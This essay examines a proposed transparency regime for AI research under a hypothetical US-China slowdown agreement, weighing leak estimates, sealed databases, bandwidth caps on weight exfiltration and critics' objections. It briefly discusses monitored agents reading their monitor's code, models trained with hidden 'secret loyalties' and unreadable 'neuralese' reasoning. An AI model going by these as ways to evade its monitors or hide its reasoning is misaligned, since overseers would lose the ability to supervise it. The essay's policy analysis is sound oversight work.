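The plan is meant for a future in which the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and can check each other's compliance without relying on trust. In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, and the full arrangement begins in 2030. Each country can see how the other uses its AI chips. Each could also destroy the other's chips, knowing that it would probably lose its own in return.

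Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it was a proposal, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart it. So the plan shows what openness might achieve under favourable conditions.

The group sets three conditions for any transparency scheme. The two governments must be able to verify the slowdown, model weights must be safe from the most capable foreign intelligence services, and the public must still be able to use frontier models. Stolen weights would help covert projects to build advanced AI in breach of the agreement.

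### Four options

The group compares four ways of handling research under such an agreement. "Algorithms" here means the methods for building and training a model, such as its architecture. The column on safety designs is inferred from what each option would release.

| Option | What leaves the research sites | What the public would see of a full safety design | How informed public debate over safety cases would be | Share of algorithms leaked |
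|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents | Most of it, apart from weights, much of the training data and some settings | Very | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and researchers going home | Whatever the redactions leave | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing except finished models | Almost none | Not informed | About 14% |
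| Ban on large-scale research | Nothing, because the research stops | Only designs for existing models | No new safety cases to debate | – |

Filtered transparency would put the researchers, their computers and a team of US and Chinese auditors inside a security boundary. The auditors could see enough to judge whether the work was safe, but everyone else would have to rely on this fairly small group to notice every mistaken assumption in a safety case.

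Algorithmic security would go further and stop the researchers and auditors from leaving the site or communicating with anyone outside, because people can memorise an algorithm. Even written reports would be risky, since someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in them. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

The group calls its leak estimates very rough. Its members say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are. The estimates also don't cover how quickly the algorithms would leak, which matters a lot if a covert project is racing to catch up.

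The figures still show what the recommendation depends on. Filtered transparency would already leak almost half the algorithms, so opening everything would leak only another 20 percentage points. If the true figure for filtered transparency were 20 per cent, the increase would be 47 points, and the case for keeping researchers behind a boundary would be much stronger.

### What would stay sealed

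Under total research transparency, companies would still own and run their data centres, but those used for research would be on shared campuses. US and Chinese monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged its work. Separate data centres would serve ordinary users and could release only the outputs of approved models.

The research records would go into two internal databases, one sealed and one open. No human, including the company's own staff, could read the sealed database, which would hold model weights, the models' internal activity, some datasets and some training settings. The open database would hold everything else, including code, instructions to models and the reasoning that models write out.

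Outsiders could request anything in the open database. For example, they could have an AI search it and write a short report on the state of a line of research. They could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as a lab's researchers. A public database would record these requests, the researchers' activities and everything that left the site.

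Outgoing data could not exceed about one megabyte a second in total, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. The limit exists because weights take up far more space than text. One megabyte a second is enough for roughly 14 billion words a day, but a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to send out a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each. A thief who could disguise the weights as 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than six years. The cap would slow theft but not prevent it, and it would work partly because the public could inspect everything that goes out.

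An outsider could read the code that the invented lab's monitor uses to alert the engineer, and check whether it led to a working stop service. Such a check might have revealed OpenAI's missing link in September 2026. The classifier's weights would stay secret, and its threshold might too. But attackers and the monitored agents could read the rest, so the lab would have to follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

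The sealed data also limits what outsiders could check. The group argues that openness would expose "secret loyalties", hidden aims that a company or government trains into a model. In a discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, however, one of the plan's authors conceded that most training data would be in the sealed database, where only AI systems could audit it. Another participant would rather have a model's weights than its code and data, because more of the existing techniques for finding bad behaviour work on weights. Paying for time to experiment on the model would partly make up for not having the weights, if the campus allowed the right experiments.

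### The argument by premise

The group's case for total research transparency rests mainly on four claims:

1. Criticism from outsiders makes safety cases better.
2. Secrecy leaves regulators dependent on company staff.
3. Labs have less reason to race when they must share their methods.
4. Poor regulation is a greater danger than covert projects.

The best evidence for opening research to outside criticism is a METR employee's account, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, of how METR gathered information for its report on four companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing a clear link to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew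 of any unlocked doors.

For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all of the companies' answers. Once the redactions were settled, more people joined the discussion and raised many points the group had not considered. This is good evidence that a few reviewers with a fixed list of questions will miss things. It is weaker evidence for telling the whole public, because a few hundred vetted specialists might have raised the same points.

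The claim about regulators is also plausible. Officials have to decide which training methods are too dangerous, and the people who know most about the newest methods work for the companies that want to use them. Rival companies could check one another's claims, but they share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an earlier post from the AI Futures Project, guesses that the public typically hears about a new frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. Government testers and METR's staff at Anthropic now see some models sooner, so regulators have a few other people to ask.

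The claim about racing is the weakest. The group's example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in numbers instead of readable words. Many researchers think that readable reasoning helps people supervise a model, but each lab has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If every lab could see and copy the others' work, none would gain a lasting advantage from neuralese, so the group expects labs not to pursue it.

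But a lab that finds a better method can still use it before anyone else. Publication may even encourage discovery, since researchers like to get credit for their work. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader reports that a member of the team accepted this point on a podcast and said that any slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come mostly from regulation. Another commenter expects companies to move towards research that is useless without their own data or hardware. That would slow the spread of methods but leave outsiders with less to test.

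The choice between openness and secrecy depends on the last claim, and so on how much a covert project could do with published algorithms. The AI Futures Project assumes that such a project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world would have the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. A covert project would therefore have about 0.5 per cent of the official projects' research computing, and the group expects it to progress slowly even with two-thirds of their algorithms.

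Several commenters doubt that computing power will stay so important. One thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and would rather criminalize sharing such knowledge. Another worries that people could use published methods to upgrade open-weight models they already have.

The plan partly answers this by steering companies towards progress that needs more chips and by banning the most dangerous lines of research. But the bans would come too late for some discoveries. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets early results in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Companies everywhere notice, and the two presidents argue before agreeing to a ban. Any covert project would have seen the results by then.

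Secrecy has a similar problem. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy would spread the danger less widely than publication, but it would leave it with the two governments that have the most chips and the best chance of hiding them.

### Objections to openness as a policy

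The group acknowledges several drawbacks. More algorithms would leak than under the alternatives. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the policy, because it would help commercial and foreign rivals. It could also encourage "safety theatre", with labs avoiding studies that might embarrass them. This last problem weakens the claim that openness improves safety cases, since outsiders can't criticise tests that labs never ran. Regulators could address it by requiring certain tests.

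Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that forced disclosure would weaken property rights and discourage companies from inventing new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticism at length and replies that discouraging them is the purpose, because nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. That answer makes sense if slowing progress is desirable, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks faster progress would do more good than harm. The paper also concedes that companies would earn much less in the short run, so they would have strong reasons to resist.

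Krier also fears that the plan would give governments too much power. The group replies that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public see what officials see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that supports more public knowledge of how companies train AI, shows why this may not reassure people. Governments would monitor AI use closely to verify the agreement, and people would by then use AI for most of their work. The plan allows some services that keep no record of what users ask, but it guarantees this for only about a millionth of the computing power it would permit. One of the plan's authors responded that it could still work if a much larger share of use were private.

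The same critique points out that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. Openness would let both governments see that a company was trying something risky, but they would then have to bargain and threaten until one gave way, and could destroy each other's chips as a last resort. Even with good information, they may make a bad decision or none. The author who replied said the group had debated how much structure to add, and invited better ideas.

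One commenter on the announcement notes plausible reasons both for publishing research and for guarding it closely, and concludes that governments should prefer policies they can reverse. Governments could relax a policy of filtered transparency later, but they could not withdraw algorithms once they were published. This is a good reason to begin with partial openness, though delaying full openness does harm if regulators make serious mistakes in the meantime.

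### Whether the argument survives without the agreement

The United States and China had agreed by the end of 2026 to talk about AI and report some incidents, but not to slow development or inspect each other's chips. Without an agreement on slowing development and inspecting chips, the fourth claim loses most of its support, because a foreign competitor would not have to hide and could use as many chips as it could get.

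For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose the leading projects have 100 million research chips, and a year of discoveries lets each chip do four times as much useful work. If equal shares of the discoveries multiply a chip's output by the same factor, a project that learned 67 per cent of them would get about 2.5 times as much work from each chip, and one that learned 14 per cent would get about 1.2 times as much. The fourfold gain and the open rival's 50 million chips are invented figures, and the calculation assumes that neither project makes discoveries of its own.

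| Follower | Chips | Research power compared with the leaders if 14% leaks | Same comparison if 67% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project, with the agreement | 0.5 million | 0.15% | 0.32% |
| Open rival, without the agreement | 50 million | 15% | 32% |

Openness roughly doubles the follower's power in both cases, which leaves a covert project tiny but gives an open rival almost a third of the leaders' power. The calculation overstates the change from present conditions, because today's labs don't keep their researchers on site and probably leak much more than 14 per cent. Even so, the group accepts the leaks because covert projects would be small, and that reason doesn't apply to a rival with tens of millions of chips.

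The claim about racing also holds only if everyone takes part. If only one lab published its methods, it would lose its advantage while its competitors kept theirs. A US law binding every American lab would reduce the incentive to race within the country, but Chinese companies could use the published work and keep their own improvements secret. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months and doubts that China feels threatened enough to accept such an invasive agreement, so publication could remain one-sided for years.

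Even an agreement that began well might collapse. A commenter on the announcement worried that if this happened after years of total transparency, no country would have a lead, and dozens of labs rather than one or two could race towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 better methods of detecting covert projects will make cheating unlikely, but those methods would come too late if the agreement failed in its first few years.

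The other two claims hold whether or not the United States and China have an agreement. Outsiders can find mistakes in a safety case, and regulators who hear only from company staff are in a poor position today. These are reasons for labs to publish more of their safety cases now. They don't require a lab to publish every training method, and those methods would help a rival most.

Safety cases and training methods are hard to separate completely. A safety case may depend on how the lab trained its model, and the METR employee's experience suggests that reviewers often can't tell in advance which details will matter. If a lab publishes the safety case without the training methods, the public will therefore be unable to check some of its claims. The lab could show the missing details to outside reviewers in confidence, which is roughly what filtered transparency would do on a larger scale.

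In the discussion of Krier's criticism, a co-author of the plan wrote that total research transparency was "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that the plan could work with less. Oza, a reader who supports the proposal, expects AI companies to dislike it and asks how anyone could get them to cooperate. The METR employee writing on Planned Obsolescence calls the proposal "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, but warns that anything short of full openness would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.
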